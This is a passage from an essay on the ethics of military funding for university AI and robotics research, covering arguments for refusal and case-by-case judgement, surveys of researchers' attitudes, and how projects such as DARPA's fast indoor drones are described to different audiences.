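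Kuipers's second reason came from watching his colleagues. He told The Village Voice that they started on a project that was "completely fine". When the grant came up for renewal, with students depending on it, the programme manager would offer to fund the same research if the proposal used a military example. At the next renewal there was less money for pure research, but the lab could continue if it worked on an application the military needed. Later the professor had to visit commanders and convince them that the invention would help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, these colleagues thought their younger selves had been naive.

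John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, had a similar experience over a shorter time. In a comment on a blog post by Leinster (2020), *The Lie of "It's Just Math"*, Baez described working on a DARPA project that was first about rescuing sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race and later about rescue in combat. He suspected that such changes were routine. He left the project, partly because he was uncomfortable with the military but mainly because he was frustrated by its demand for quick results. The pressure that Kuipers described therefore seems real, but people can resist it, at least when they have another income.

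It is also hard to tell corrupted judgement from learning. A professor who spends time with soldiers may learn that their needs are more serious than they looked from campus, and may really have been naive before. Kuipers's account doesn't settle which is the case, and a professor in the middle of such a change is badly placed to judge. This is a reason for researchers to decide in advance what they will not do, even if they don't refuse all defence funding.

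Wiener also worried about scientists' judgement. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reported a lecture in which he said that scientists' new importance to government and industry could endanger their "intellectual health". Researchers have also tried to measure whether defence money changes what whole fields study.

### Making the military normal

Jade Master, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Riverside, applied the case for refusal to research that seems too abstract to hurt anyone. Master works on category theory, a very general study of mathematical structures and the relations between them. According to Leinster, the main claims of Master's article are that DoD wants access to the mathematical community as well as to its results, that no mathematics is too abstract to be useful to DoD, that DoD wants to make its presence normal in other communities too, and that it will lie.

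The first claim has some support. In 2014 a team based at Carnegie Mellon announced a $7.5 million Air Force grant for homotopy type theory, an approach to the foundations of mathematics. The grant would pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, visitors, meetings and conferences. An agency that funds all this gets to know most of the people in a small field, even if it never uses their research. The fourth claim is harder to support. A project that changes direction, as Baez's did, may only show that the sponsor's priorities changed.

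Master also rejected the joke that taking military money is fine because the research is useless, warning in a 2021 discussion on Category Theory Zulip, an online forum, that people might believe it. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, kept a note on the subject on his bulletin board, according to The Village Voice. Adapted from the philosopher John Passmore, it said that scientists who accept money from the Office of Naval Research are cheating if they know their work will be useless to it, and are responsible for the outcome if they know it will be useful. The note's reasoning rules out the joke's excuse, but doesn't cover the common case in which a scientist doesn't know whether the work will be useful. Potter relied on civil funders.

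The argument about normality is that a funder can advertise the research it supports and so make its other activities look respectable. Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan made this argument in a robotics magazine article, *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get Our Funding* (2019). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had said much the same to Beers in 1987. She did not want to "legitimize the current structure of things", though she was then helping with a project that DARPA partly funded.

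Mike Shulman, a member of the homotopy type theory team, replied to Leinster that someone who thinks the US military does more good than harm has no reason to mind this, and that the military must keep improving its technology because its adversaries will. Not all refusers are pacifists. *Why I do not accept funding from the armed forces*, a statement on a Colorado State University website, grants that the country may need an army but objects to torture, imprisonment without trial and the killing of children by drones. Someone who refuses for these reasons could take the money if the army's conduct improved, but Kuipers could not.

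### Researchers as "implicated subjects"

*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) draws many of these arguments together. The two Montreal AI researchers presented it in April 2026 at a workshop on AI and peace at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They took the idea of the "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg. It describes someone who helps to sustain an unjust system or benefits from it, but did not create it, does not control it and does not directly carry out the harm.

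They argue that AI researchers are in this position with respect to AI-enabled weapons. Researchers contribute methods and trained people, and in return they get grants, high salaries, travel and status, so it is irrelevant whether a particular researcher intended to help an army. It also matters little whether someone else would have written the paper, because the claim is about a person's place in a system, not the effect of one decision.

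The concept of implication does not assign guilt. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say that it describes a social position and not a person's identity, that it changes over a lifetime, and that most people are implicated in some injustices and victims of others. They want researchers to ask what they can change from their own position. This may make the argument easier for colleagues to accept, but it also makes it less useful for deciding whether to take a grant. A roboticist who refuses all defence money still publishes methods that armies can use, and may earn more because arms companies compete for people with the same skills. If both the refuser and the grant holder are implicated, the argument needs another reason why refusing is better. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that military grants bring academics and armed forces closer together and normalise the relationship, which is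 close to Master's argument.

They also cite a 16-fold rise in the potential value of DoD's AI spending between 2022 and 2023, to $4.3 billion. That figure is a maximum, like the headline value of Carnegie Mellon's contract, so it is weak evidence about university labs. DoD's large share of federal money for university computer science supports their point better.

The paper's main practical advice is to avoid military funding where possible and seek money from civil agencies, professional societies, foundations, companies with an ethical mission and crowdfunding. It also recommends discussion groups, unions, protests and whistleblowing. It advises researchers who can't avoid military money to examine how their work serves military aims and to look for ways to "sabotage" those aims through collective action. This last suggestion is the most doubtful, because a researcher who takes the money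 while secretly working against its purpose is deceiving the sponsor, unlike one who openly declines to extend a project. The paper doesn't say which forms of sabotage are acceptable.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia largely accept the critics' point about tenure. They say early-career researchers often have little freedom and international students may take extra risks by protesting, whereas tenured professors can influence funding decisions, research agendas and partnerships. So they don't expect the same sacrifice from everyone, and a professor with several possible funders has more reason to refuse than a student who would lose their salary.

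## The case for judging each project

Many academics accept that armies have legitimate needs but think that some military work is wrong or too dangerous, so somebody has to judge each project. Even some campaigners against autonomous weapons agree. Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020), in *Conflicted intelligence*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, wrote that working with armed forces is not necessarily a problem, and gave autonomous take-off, navigation and refuelling as examples of less controversial uses.

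In *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper for a network of research universities, Rees (2026) describes case-by-case judgement as the normal practice in Britain and the Netherlands. Universities there weigh a project's scientific merit, the funder's conditions and their own capacity. Rees, a vice-provost at UCL, adds that this approach is flexible but "can lack principled boundaries". People have proposed several such boundaries, but each is hard to apply in some cases.

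### Weapons and non-weapons: Crusher

The simplest rule is that a university shouldn't build weapons. Carnegie Mellon's Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle of about 6.5 tons that could drive itself across rough country, met that rule because the university put no weapon on it. The university's National Robotics Engineering Center unveiled Crusher in 2006, and DARPA and the Army spent at least $35 million on the programme.

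Randal Bryant, the dean of computer science, said in the university publication Carnegie Mellon Today that the technology would be useful wherever "reliable transportation must be provided in difficult or dangerous environments". This was a fair description of one use, since roadside bombs were killing American convoy crews in Iraq at the time and driverless trucks would have spared some of them.

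Carnegie Mellon expected Crusher to influence the Army's next generation of unmanned vehicles, and gave it a surveillance mast that could be raised. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Crusher*, the programme needed test vehicles that could carry "a variety of mission payloads". The National Robotics Engineering Center's brochure, also titled *Crusher*, has the heading "Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle". In late 2007 Army Technology reported that the center would improve Crusher's manoeuvring and then integrate the vehicle with military organisations.

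A payload can be food, a camera or a machine gun. The university did the hard part, which was getting a heavy vehicle to find its own way across open country. Mounting a gun is routine work for an arms company. Whether a project breaks the rule against building weapons therefore depends on who does the last and easiest step.

The rule works no better for Black Knight, a prototype unmanned combat vehicle from the arms company BAE Systems. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Black Knight* lists the university's contribution as sensing, remote control and autonomy. The university again built no gun, but it was plainly helping to build a fighting vehicle. A better test would be what the sponsor wants the whole system to do and how much work remains before an armed version exists. Black Knight fails that test. Crusher is a harder case because it was a research vehicle that could have led to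 either a supply truck or a combat vehicle, but its sponsors' interest in combat was clear from the start.

### Defence, attack and rescue

Some researchers will work on defence but not on attack. The two can be hard to separate, even in an interceptor that shoots down attacking drones. Its software has to find a moving object, follow it and steer into it, which is also what a drone needs to do to hit a truck. An army with good protection against drones can also advance more easily. The distinction still has some value, because software trained and tested only on small drones against the sky would need more work before it could be used to hit vehicles on the ground. Sometimes the sponsor makes the offensive purpose explicit. Carnegie Mellon has worked on OFFSET, a DARPA programme for robot swarms in cities, whose name stands for "OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics".

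The line between humanitarian and battlefield work is more reliable. At the University of Twente and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, staff and students use a drone with a thermal camera to find landmines, and are now adding a remote-controlled rover to dig them up. ter Denge (2026) reported in *Alliance VU-UT werkt nu ook aan uitgraven landmijnen* that the aim is to make clearance cheap, because the cost often prevents it. Armies also need to find mines, for instance when they attack through a minefield, but they then have to open a lane quickly under fire, and a cheap rover that digs up one mine at a time would be of little help. The humanitarian purpose has shaped the design, so the military can't easily adopt it. The team would have reason to reconsider if a sponsor offered to fund a much faster, armoured version.

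A humanitarian label means less when the method is general. A program that predicts extreme weather can help a relief agency evacuate people before a flood and help an air force plan its raids.

### Distance from use

Other researchers accept basic research and refuse work that is close to deployment. Rees separates three kinds of research with military relevance: technologies that export-control law covers precisely, a much wider range that interests defence planners but that the law doesn't control, and almost any other knowledge, which might find a military use one day. Universities have most trouble with the second group, which includes AI for autonomous systems that could guide a car, a hospital robot or a missile.

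DARPA's fast indoor drones belong in that group. The teams were doing research, and navigation is on PAX's list of less controversial uses. But their software, unlike navigation software for a large transport aircraft, would also suit a small drone carrying explosives, so the type of technology alone isn't enough to settle the question.

Beck and colleagues consider a project risky when it combines close military collaboration with technology relevant to autonomous weapons, such as sensors, target-tracking software, chips or robot parts. Both conditions are needed because the list of technologies alone would cover most of robotics.

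Rees doubts that the funder should matter so much. Because armies can read published results, a university that takes civil money for a project and refuses defence money for identical work may be making only a symbolic gesture. This is a good objection when the lab produces only a paper. But close collaboration also gives the army working prototypes, tests on its own terrain and direct access to the people who built the system. Researchers who refuse to collaborate withhold these things, even if the army can still read about the method.

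### Human control

Many people who would help an army in other ways draw their firmest line at lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The hard cases are systems that do part of this job. Project Maven, a DoD programme, uses software to pick out objects in drone footage, and people decide what to do about them. Beck and colleagues report that an Army AI group based at Carnegie Mellon developed algorithms of this kind. Such software stays within this line as long as people really do decide. But an autonomous weapon would need much the same software to choose its targets, and a lab usually can't control whether the army later removes the person from the decision.

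Research meant to make autonomous weapons safer or more lawful is even harder to judge. In 2019 the University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales in Canberra announced a five-year project, with about A$9 million of Australian defence money, to build ethics into such weapons, an aim close to Arkin's. Beck and colleagues called the project worrying because it seemed to make the weapons legitimate. Rees gives a similar example, research on checking that autonomous systems behave as intended, and says that some academics would see it as an ethical duty and others as complicity.

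As in the dispute over AICRAFT, much depends on whether armies would field the systems anyway. With autonomous weapons, people also disagree about whether even a well-tested one would be acceptable. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill has little reason to help make such machines more accurate.

### What surveys of AI researchers have found

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers distinguish between kinds of military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on academics. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent gave a view on two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on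 lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. On average, respondents slightly favoured work on logistics.

Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to. These answers were hypothetical, and people often find it harder to resign than to say they would. Asked about a real case, 59% of respondents supported Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract, and 9% opposed it.

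Respondents also had little trust in armed forces. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to use advanced AI in the public's interest at 0.73, while the American public rated it at 1.56. Some respondents may therefore object more to the institution that would use a project than to the project itself.

CSET surveyed AI professionals in American industry rather than universities. Between March and May 2020 it emailed about 4,000 of them in six US cities or regions and received 160 replies. Nearly 40% were neutral about working on DoD-funded projects, slightly more than felt positive. Respondents most often said a global benefit, such as disaster relief, would make them more willing. A majority also said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research, and just over 40% if the applications were defensive rather than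 offensive. The most common reason for reluctance was discomfort with what DoD might do with the work, followed by practical complaints about paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing.

CSET also ran an experiment in which it described one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent and asked whether they would be willing to work on it. 86% were willing to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, and 81% to do so with allies. Only 42% were willing to build augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. The groups were tiny, with the 42% representing eight people out of 19, but the gap between relief work and battlefield work was statistically significant and fits the results from Zhang and colleagues. Whether a project was American or international made no clear difference.

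Among people who already disliked DoD work, 45% said that administrative or non-combat uses would make them more willing to do it, but only 9% said that a greater foreign threat would. Among those who felt positive about it, the figures were 25% and 40%. Appeals to national danger may therefore persuade mainly people who already view DoD work favorably.

Both surveys have sampling problems. Only 4% of the people CSET contacted responded, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. CSET found that its sample resembled the wider group in location, employer size and type of work, but it couldn't check whether their opinions were similar too. Zhang and colleagues had a better response rate, but their survey left out most people who don't publish at the two conferences, including many roboticists. Of their respondents, 91% were men.

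RAND, an American research organisation, later surveyed software engineers with scenarios that varied the distance from the battlefield, the destructiveness of the action and the amount of human oversight. These factors are close to the distinctions discussed above. According to a summary on the website of the bookseller Menrva Books, most respondents did not oppose DoD's basic mission or many military uses of AI. CSET compared RAND's results with its own and found that most respondents in both surveys were willing to work on DoD projects.

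The surveys by CSET and Zhang and colleagues came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led Ng and others to speak up for military work, and before ChatGPT and the largest AI companies' contracts with DoD. Opinion could have moved in either direction since then, and there appears to be no comparable survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares support for different military uses of AI, but among 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, surveyed in January 2026. An Instagram poll by a Rotterdam student and staff magazine, reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Does the EUR community want to engage in defence research?*, found only a quarter in favour of working with defence. The magazine's followers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence about researchers in general.

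### PAX's advice to universities

If universities are to judge projects one by one, they need a way of doing it. PAX's 2020 report recommended that they:

- commit publicly not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons;
- write this into a clear policy, under which an ethics committee assesses each new project and the university considers the possible uses of all the technology it develops;
- add a clause to contracts, especially with defence ministries and arms companies, that forbids the use of the results in such weapons;
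- make sure that staff know what others are using their technology for and can discuss their concerns openly.

The contract clause is probably the weakest of these. US law gives the government a free licence to use inventions it has paid for, so DoD is unlikely to accept such a limit. The clause also can't bind a stranger who reads a published paper. It would work better against a single company that needs the lab's unpublished software. The committee could do more, but Rees warns that many universities lack the expertise to assess security risks for every significant collaboration.

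A committee also needs to know what a project is for. PublicSource found that one Carnegie Mellon award, worth about $5 million, was described only as relating to "AI fusion", and that another was meant to help AI systems "enable decision dominance in volatile environments". Those descriptions are too vague for anyone to apply any of the lines above. The full proposals should contain more detail, which is a reason to have people inside the university judge projects before it signs.

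The closest example of PAX's advice in practice predates the report. After researchers threatened a boycott in 2018, the South Korean university KAIST promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons and adopted a code of ethics for AI. Under the code, AI must never injure people, and a person must confirm the final decision when the risk is high. The code covers how a finished system should behave, but not which contracts the university may sign.

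No university appears to have publicly adopted the whole list since 2020, and much of the change in Europe has been towards closer ties with defence. Rees notes that several German universities have reconsidered or dropped their civil clauses. In the Netherlands, where PAX is based, the universities' association signed a letter of intent with the defence ministry in September 2026. Cursor's *Universities and Ministry of Defense sign letter of intent* (2026) reported that the letter followed a series of talks about academic freedom. Vox magazine's *Universiteiten willen nog meer samenwerken met Defensie* (2026) attributed the universities' interest to the billions of euros in extra funding the ministry is due to receive, part of which it has reserved for knowledge and innovation.

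Könning and Akkerman (2026) criticised the Dutch agreement in *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding*, a report for a student union and a campaign against the arms trade. They wrote that there has been little fundamental debate about whether closer ties are desirable, and that some staff are afraid to voice their worries in public. The second claim is based on the experience of the contributors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the fear is. Such fear would be a serious problem for case-by-case judgement, which relies on people who know a project being willing to object to it.

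### Article 36 and what it can catch

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, an academic at Eindhoven University of Technology and a reservist in the Dutch armed forces, took a more favourable view in *Defense-related research* (October 2026). She argued that defence should benefit from science, as health care, education and business do. Dutch researchers owe some of their academic freedom to the armed forces, she wrote, and anyone who isn't an absolute pacifist has to accept that an army needs the means to fight. In her view, the army should be able to fund research that meets its needs, as other professions do. She considered it a problem if the ministry interferes with the scientific content, but wrote that companies that fund research can do that too.

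The comparison with medicine works for the right to fund research, but it leaves out the main objection to military projects, which is that some of them help to kill. Boshuijzen-van Burken partly deals with this by advising researchers to keep in mind Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

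The duty to review a weapon begins with its "study", so a review can catch an unlawful idea before anyone builds it. Suppose a lab proposes a small explosive device that stays in place and explodes when its camera recognises a soldier. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines prohibits mines that explode because a person comes near, however good their image recognition, so a Dutch reviewer should stop the project. Finland left that treaty in early 2026, so a Finnish reviewer could reach a different answer.

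Most AI and robotics research gives a reviewer nothing so definite to examine. A method for fast indoor flight triggers the duty of legal review only when a state proposes to use it in a weapon, perhaps years later and without the lab's knowledge. Even for a planned weapon, nobody can tell from an early prototype how often it will mistake a farmer for a soldier, because that depends on the final sensors, the training data, the orders and where it is used. The software may also change after the review, so *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), from the Hague think tank HCSS, calls for continuous legal reviews of modified systems. It also notes that a UN expert group's 2026 report on autonomous weapons places few direct obligations on the companies that develop them.

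The review is also a state's duty, not a university's. A professor can't demand one, and governments rarely publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, although DoD policy requires its own legal reviews. A review determines only whether a weapon is lawful, so it won't stop a government from using a lawful weapon in an unjust war.

Researchers can still use Article 36 to decide what to ask a sponsor: whether the project is part of a weapon, who will review it and when, and whether the reviewers will see the lab's test results. They can also record the conditions in which their system fails, such as poor light or crowded streets, as evidence for later reviewers.

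Export control is the law that most often applies to European universities at the research stage. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake identified it as the main legal tool for keeping dual-use technology out of the wrong hands, according to Asser Institute's *[New publication] Governing dual-use technologies* (2026). It can stop a lab from sending sensitive software to a partner abroad, but it doesn't cover how the country's own army will use that software.

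## How researchers describe military uses in proposals, papers and press releases

Researchers and sponsors describe a defence-funded project differently to different readers, and outsiders depend on those descriptions to judge it. Programme managers want to know what soldiers would gain from the work, reviewers at robotics conferences care mainly about whether the method is new, and university press offices want a story that most people will like. The public documents from Fast Lightweight Autonomy, DARPA's programme on fast indoor flight, show how much accounts of the same work can differ.

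### One drone project for different readers

DARPA announced its call for proposals under the headline "Speedy, Agile UAVs Envisioned for Troops in Urban Missions" (UAVs are drones). The announcement, *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014), lists military patrols before rescue teams. DARPA's programme page also began with a military example, "scanning for threats inside a building before military teams enter", followed by finding a downed pilot in hostile territory and then finding earthquake survivors.

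The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory won $5.5 million over three years. The university's press release, on its news site Penn Today, named DARPA as the sponsor but mentioned only disasters as a use. Vijay Kumar, the engineering dean who led the project, said a small, fast robot that could get through a collapsed building or a nuclear plant in meltdown "has the power to save lives". The student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2015), quoted the release but described the grant as part of an effort "to expand the U.S. military's drone program". Draper, which worked with MIT on the same programme, mentioned hidden combatants as well as trapped victims in its release.

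The Penn engineers wrote their papers for other roboticists. Mohta, Liu and colleagues (2017) began *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* with a list of uses for quadcopters. The first was "Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance", a military term, followed by aerial photography, inspecting structures and helping first responders. They wrote that DARPA's programme had motivated the problem and linked to its web page. More than twenty pages later, they thanked DARPA for its grants in a single line, but they didn't explain what it wanted the drone for.

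A shorter paper from the same lab, *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight* (Mohta, Sun and colleagues, 2018), no longer listed reconnaissance. It said people might need a drone quickly for "surveillance or monitoring purposes", for example after a natural disaster or an industrial accident. The paper was more open about its funding, and a footnote on the first page credited DARPA, NASA and an Army Research Laboratory agreement that dates from 2008.

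*Battlefield Game Changer* (Shapiro, 2017), an article in the Air Force magazine *Airman*, gave military readers a different account of the work at MIT and Penn. It began with drones that can "vaporize the target" and presented the research as a way to keep special operations troops out of danger. A combat rescue officer told the magazine that anything that helped rescue teams "move, shoot, and communicate" was welcome. The Penn lab reposted the article on its own website.

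By 2018 the military use was more concrete. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes tests in a mock town in Georgia, where the drone from MIT and Draper recognised parked cars and sent pictures of them to a handheld map app that US forces already had. DARPA also announced that the Army Research Laboratory would receive the algorithms and develop them further for possible military applications.

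These accounts are all accurate in what they include, since the same drone could do everything they mention. But someone who read only Penn's press release would not have learned that DARPA intended soldiers to be the first users.

### Search and rescue as the lead example

Roboticists often introduce their work with search and rescue, and with good reason. It is easy to picture, it needs much the same abilities as a military search, and armed forces also carry out rescues. Penn's GRASP Lab now leads a team in a DARPA competition to build robots that find and assess casualties. Its *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes the aim as helping first responders, and reports that DARPA chose the team for the finals in November 2026. Army medics could use the same robots, and few people would object.

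The rescue example is less reassuring when the software has to find people. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms in disasters, argues that categories can move between settings as easily as machines can, so a label that marks someone as needing rescue might later mark a security threat. The hard part for a drone searching a building is detecting people, and whether they are treated as victims or targets depends on who sent the drone.

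Some researchers describe the rescue uses of their work first and then discuss military uses as well. The roboticist Davide Scaramuzza runs a drone group in Zurich that, according to the University of Zurich's *In the media*, develops "novel search and rescue technologies". The next paragraph of that text is about researchers' fears that armed forces will use such drones.

### People as "objects"

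In computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, the neutral word "object" can include people. Picking out cars, chairs and pedestrians in a picture is called "object detection". In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) found papers and patents that explicitly count people as objects, including a patent on identifying "objects such as people and vehicles". Other papers never mentioned people in the text. One paper on classifying objects included the classes "person" and "person sitting", but these appeared only in tiny labels in a figure. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told the technology news site 404 Media that this usage makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

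The word also has an innocent explanation, because the same software does find all these things. But the word makes a paper harder to assess for readers who don't know the convention. In DARPA's account of the 2018 tests, the "objects of interest" were parked cars, but an army could use the same phrase for people.

Kalluri and colleagues also measured how often computer-vision research leads to surveillance technology. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, CVPR, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as surveillance-related if it contained any word from a list of surveillance terms. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold.

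Six members of the team also read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. They judged that 90% of these documents described ways to extract data about people, and that 68% dealt with human bodies or body parts. Only 1% were solely about non-human things. These figures come from the 2023 preprint of the study, which *Nature* published in 2025.

The study is good evidence that computer-vision research is commonly used for surveillance, and that authors often know their methods work on people. However, the 90% includes methods that analyse homes, offices and streets, which many people wouldn't call surveillance. Patent lawyers tend to list every possible use, so a single surveillance term may not show what the product is for, and a citation doesn't prove that the inventor relied on the paper. The close reading covered only papers that a patent had cited. The study also did not separate military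 uses, such as Air Force drones, from civilian ones, such as shop security cameras.

### What authors write when a conference asks about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply, and about a quarter did so in theoretical subjects. Words meaning "positive" appeared more often than words meaning "negative".

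Ashurst and colleagues also counted the words in the statements. Among words linked to applications or misuse, "medical" appeared 238 times, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. Their list ends with "industry" at 73 and does not include "military". If they left out no more frequent word, "military" appeared in fewer than 4% of statements. Some authors may have written "weapons" or "defence" instead, so this only roughly indicates how rarely they raised the subject.

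Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) coded 300 broader impact statements by hand for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described only benefits. Others wrote that the consequences would depend on the application, so they were hard to discuss. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, the most common concerns were bias (24% of the sample), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%).

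The requirement partly explains the lack of attention to military use. The official guidance was thin, and Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors confused the statement with the "broader impacts" section of a grant application, where researchers usually describe benefits. Authors also had little to gain from a thorough answer. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that NeurIPS did not reject papers because of the statement alone.

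NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist guidelines, which the robotics paper *HABIT* (2026) reproduces in full, list disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of malicious or unintended use, but not weapons. Under the guidelines, authors should point out any "direct path" to a harmful application but need not discuss remote ones. A paper on a general method for training neural networks can therefore reasonably omit military uses. That omission is much harder to justify when a lab's sponsor has published the military use it wants.

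Roboticists sometimes mention military use in their papers. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) states in its checklist that the work adds no harms beyond those that already exist, "say military usage", without elaborating. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review of research on walking robots, describes lethal autonomous weapons as a dangerous application and calls for a ban on their development and use. As a long review of a whole field, it had room to discuss the issue and did not have to criticise a particular sponsor.

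### Who must learn about the money

DoD's standard terms require researchers to acknowledge its support in their publications. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an account of the drone programme's tests, has a typical footnote that credits DARPA and "SPAWARSYSCEN Atlantic", gives a contract number and includes a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. Most readers would not recognise "SPAWARSYSCEN Atlantic" as a Navy engineering centre, and the footnote does not explain what the funders wanted from the work.

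NeurIPS also requires authors to declare their funding, but only in the final version, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. The people who check a paper for possible harms therefore normally don't know whether a military agency funded it.

The US government publishes its awards in an online database with the recipient, the amount and a short description, which can be as vague as the one PublicSource found for Carnegie Mellon's "AI fusion" award. The agency and the university keep the full proposal. Anyone can ask for a funded proposal under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may black out technical and commercial details. State law usually requires public universities to release contracts, but private ones such as MIT and Penn can refuse. Federal law also requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Education Department.

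In spring 2024, student protesters demanded that MIT end research sponsored by Israel's defence ministry, which by their count had paid the institute about $11 million over roughly a decade. Some of the projects concerned drone navigation, and the students argued that this work helped an army they accused of genocide in Gaza. MIT's administration refused, defending professors' academic freedom to choose their research and its sponsors. The professors could also publish their results, since MIT does its classified research off campus. This answered the charge of secrecy, but the students mainly objected to who would benefit from the research. They could raise that objection only because they knew who the sponsor was.

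In other cases, critics complain about a lack of debate even though the university has announced the work. Klare (2023), in *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, argued that universities had welcomed military centres onto their campuses without serious discussion, and asked whether administrators were being fully open about these ties. One example was an AI centre on MIT's main campus, funded with $15 million from the Air Force, where Air Force personnel work alongside students. MIT had publicised the centre, and Maria Zuber, its vice-president for research, said that it fitted "MIT's core value of service to the nation" and that researchers could choose whether to take part.

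Student journalists piece together many of these ties, as The Daily Pennsylvanian did with the drone grant. A more recent example is *Examining UC Irvine’s defense research network* (Kahf, 2026), published in June by the student newspaper of the University of California, Irvine. Because that university is public, reporters can use the state's records law to check its contracts, an option they would not have at MIT.

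Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched each sponsor's website, the wider web and six databases of arms and surveillance companies, and found military or surveillance ties for 44% of the sponsors. About 30% of those sponsors did not disclose the ties publicly, so a researcher can't rely on a sponsor's own website to learn about its military business. The 44% figure covers entire companies, so a firm may count because of a contract unrelated to the research its staff present.

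### Dual use as a selling point

Researchers have the most reason to describe military uses in proposals. DARPA normally judges proposals on scientific merit, potential contribution to its mission and cost, so an applicant has to explain the military value that a press release can leave out. NSF instead asks about benefits to society. A lab that applies to both learns to describe the same method in two ways. Some of Kuipers's colleagues had to add a military example to keep a grant they already held.

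Dual use, in the engineers' sense, can appeal to both civil and military sponsors. Civil funders see a possible benefit to industry, and for DoD a civil market makes parts cheaper and keeps companies interested. J.C. Ledé, who managed the drone programme in 2018, praised the new algorithms because they could turn ordinary commercial vehicles into "capable operational systems". Scaramuzza made a similar point in Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?*, saying that all robotics can serve defence "but also the other way around" and giving the internet and GPS as examples.

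Some universities advertise the military purpose directly. Klare quotes the University of Dayton, whose research institute won an $88 million contract for autonomous aircraft, as saying that it would support the Air Force's "quest to increase its capabilities in autonomy". Such a statement attracts customers to an institute that depends on defence contracts, but a department that recruits students from many countries may have more to lose by making one.

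### Concealment, habit or uncertainty

Researchers who leave out a military use may be hiding it, following the habits of their field, or unsure whether anyone will use their work that way. To prove concealment, a critic would have to show that the researchers knew about the use and deliberately left it out. The best evidence is private documents, such as the leaked 2018 emails that Garcia and Katirai cite about Google's efforts to hide its part in Project Maven.

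Nothing comparable has emerged about the Penn drones. Concealment is unlikely, because the lab named DARPA in its press release and in both papers, and it reposted an article called "Battlefield Game Changer". Comparing the lab's proposal with its press release would be a stronger test, since it would show how much the engineers themselves had written about military uses.

Habit explains the Penn case better than avoidance does. In 2018 the same lab built a swarm of small drones with money from NSF and the chip maker Qualcomm. Kumar again pointed to emergency responders, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2018), so the lab used the rescue example even without a military sponsor to play down. One project can't show what a whole field does, but a larger study could take labs that have both civil and military grants and compare how often their papers on similar topics mention military uses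 under each kind of funding. Similar rates would suggest habit, while fewer mentions in the military-funded papers would make avoidance more likely. There appears to be no published study of this kind for robotics.

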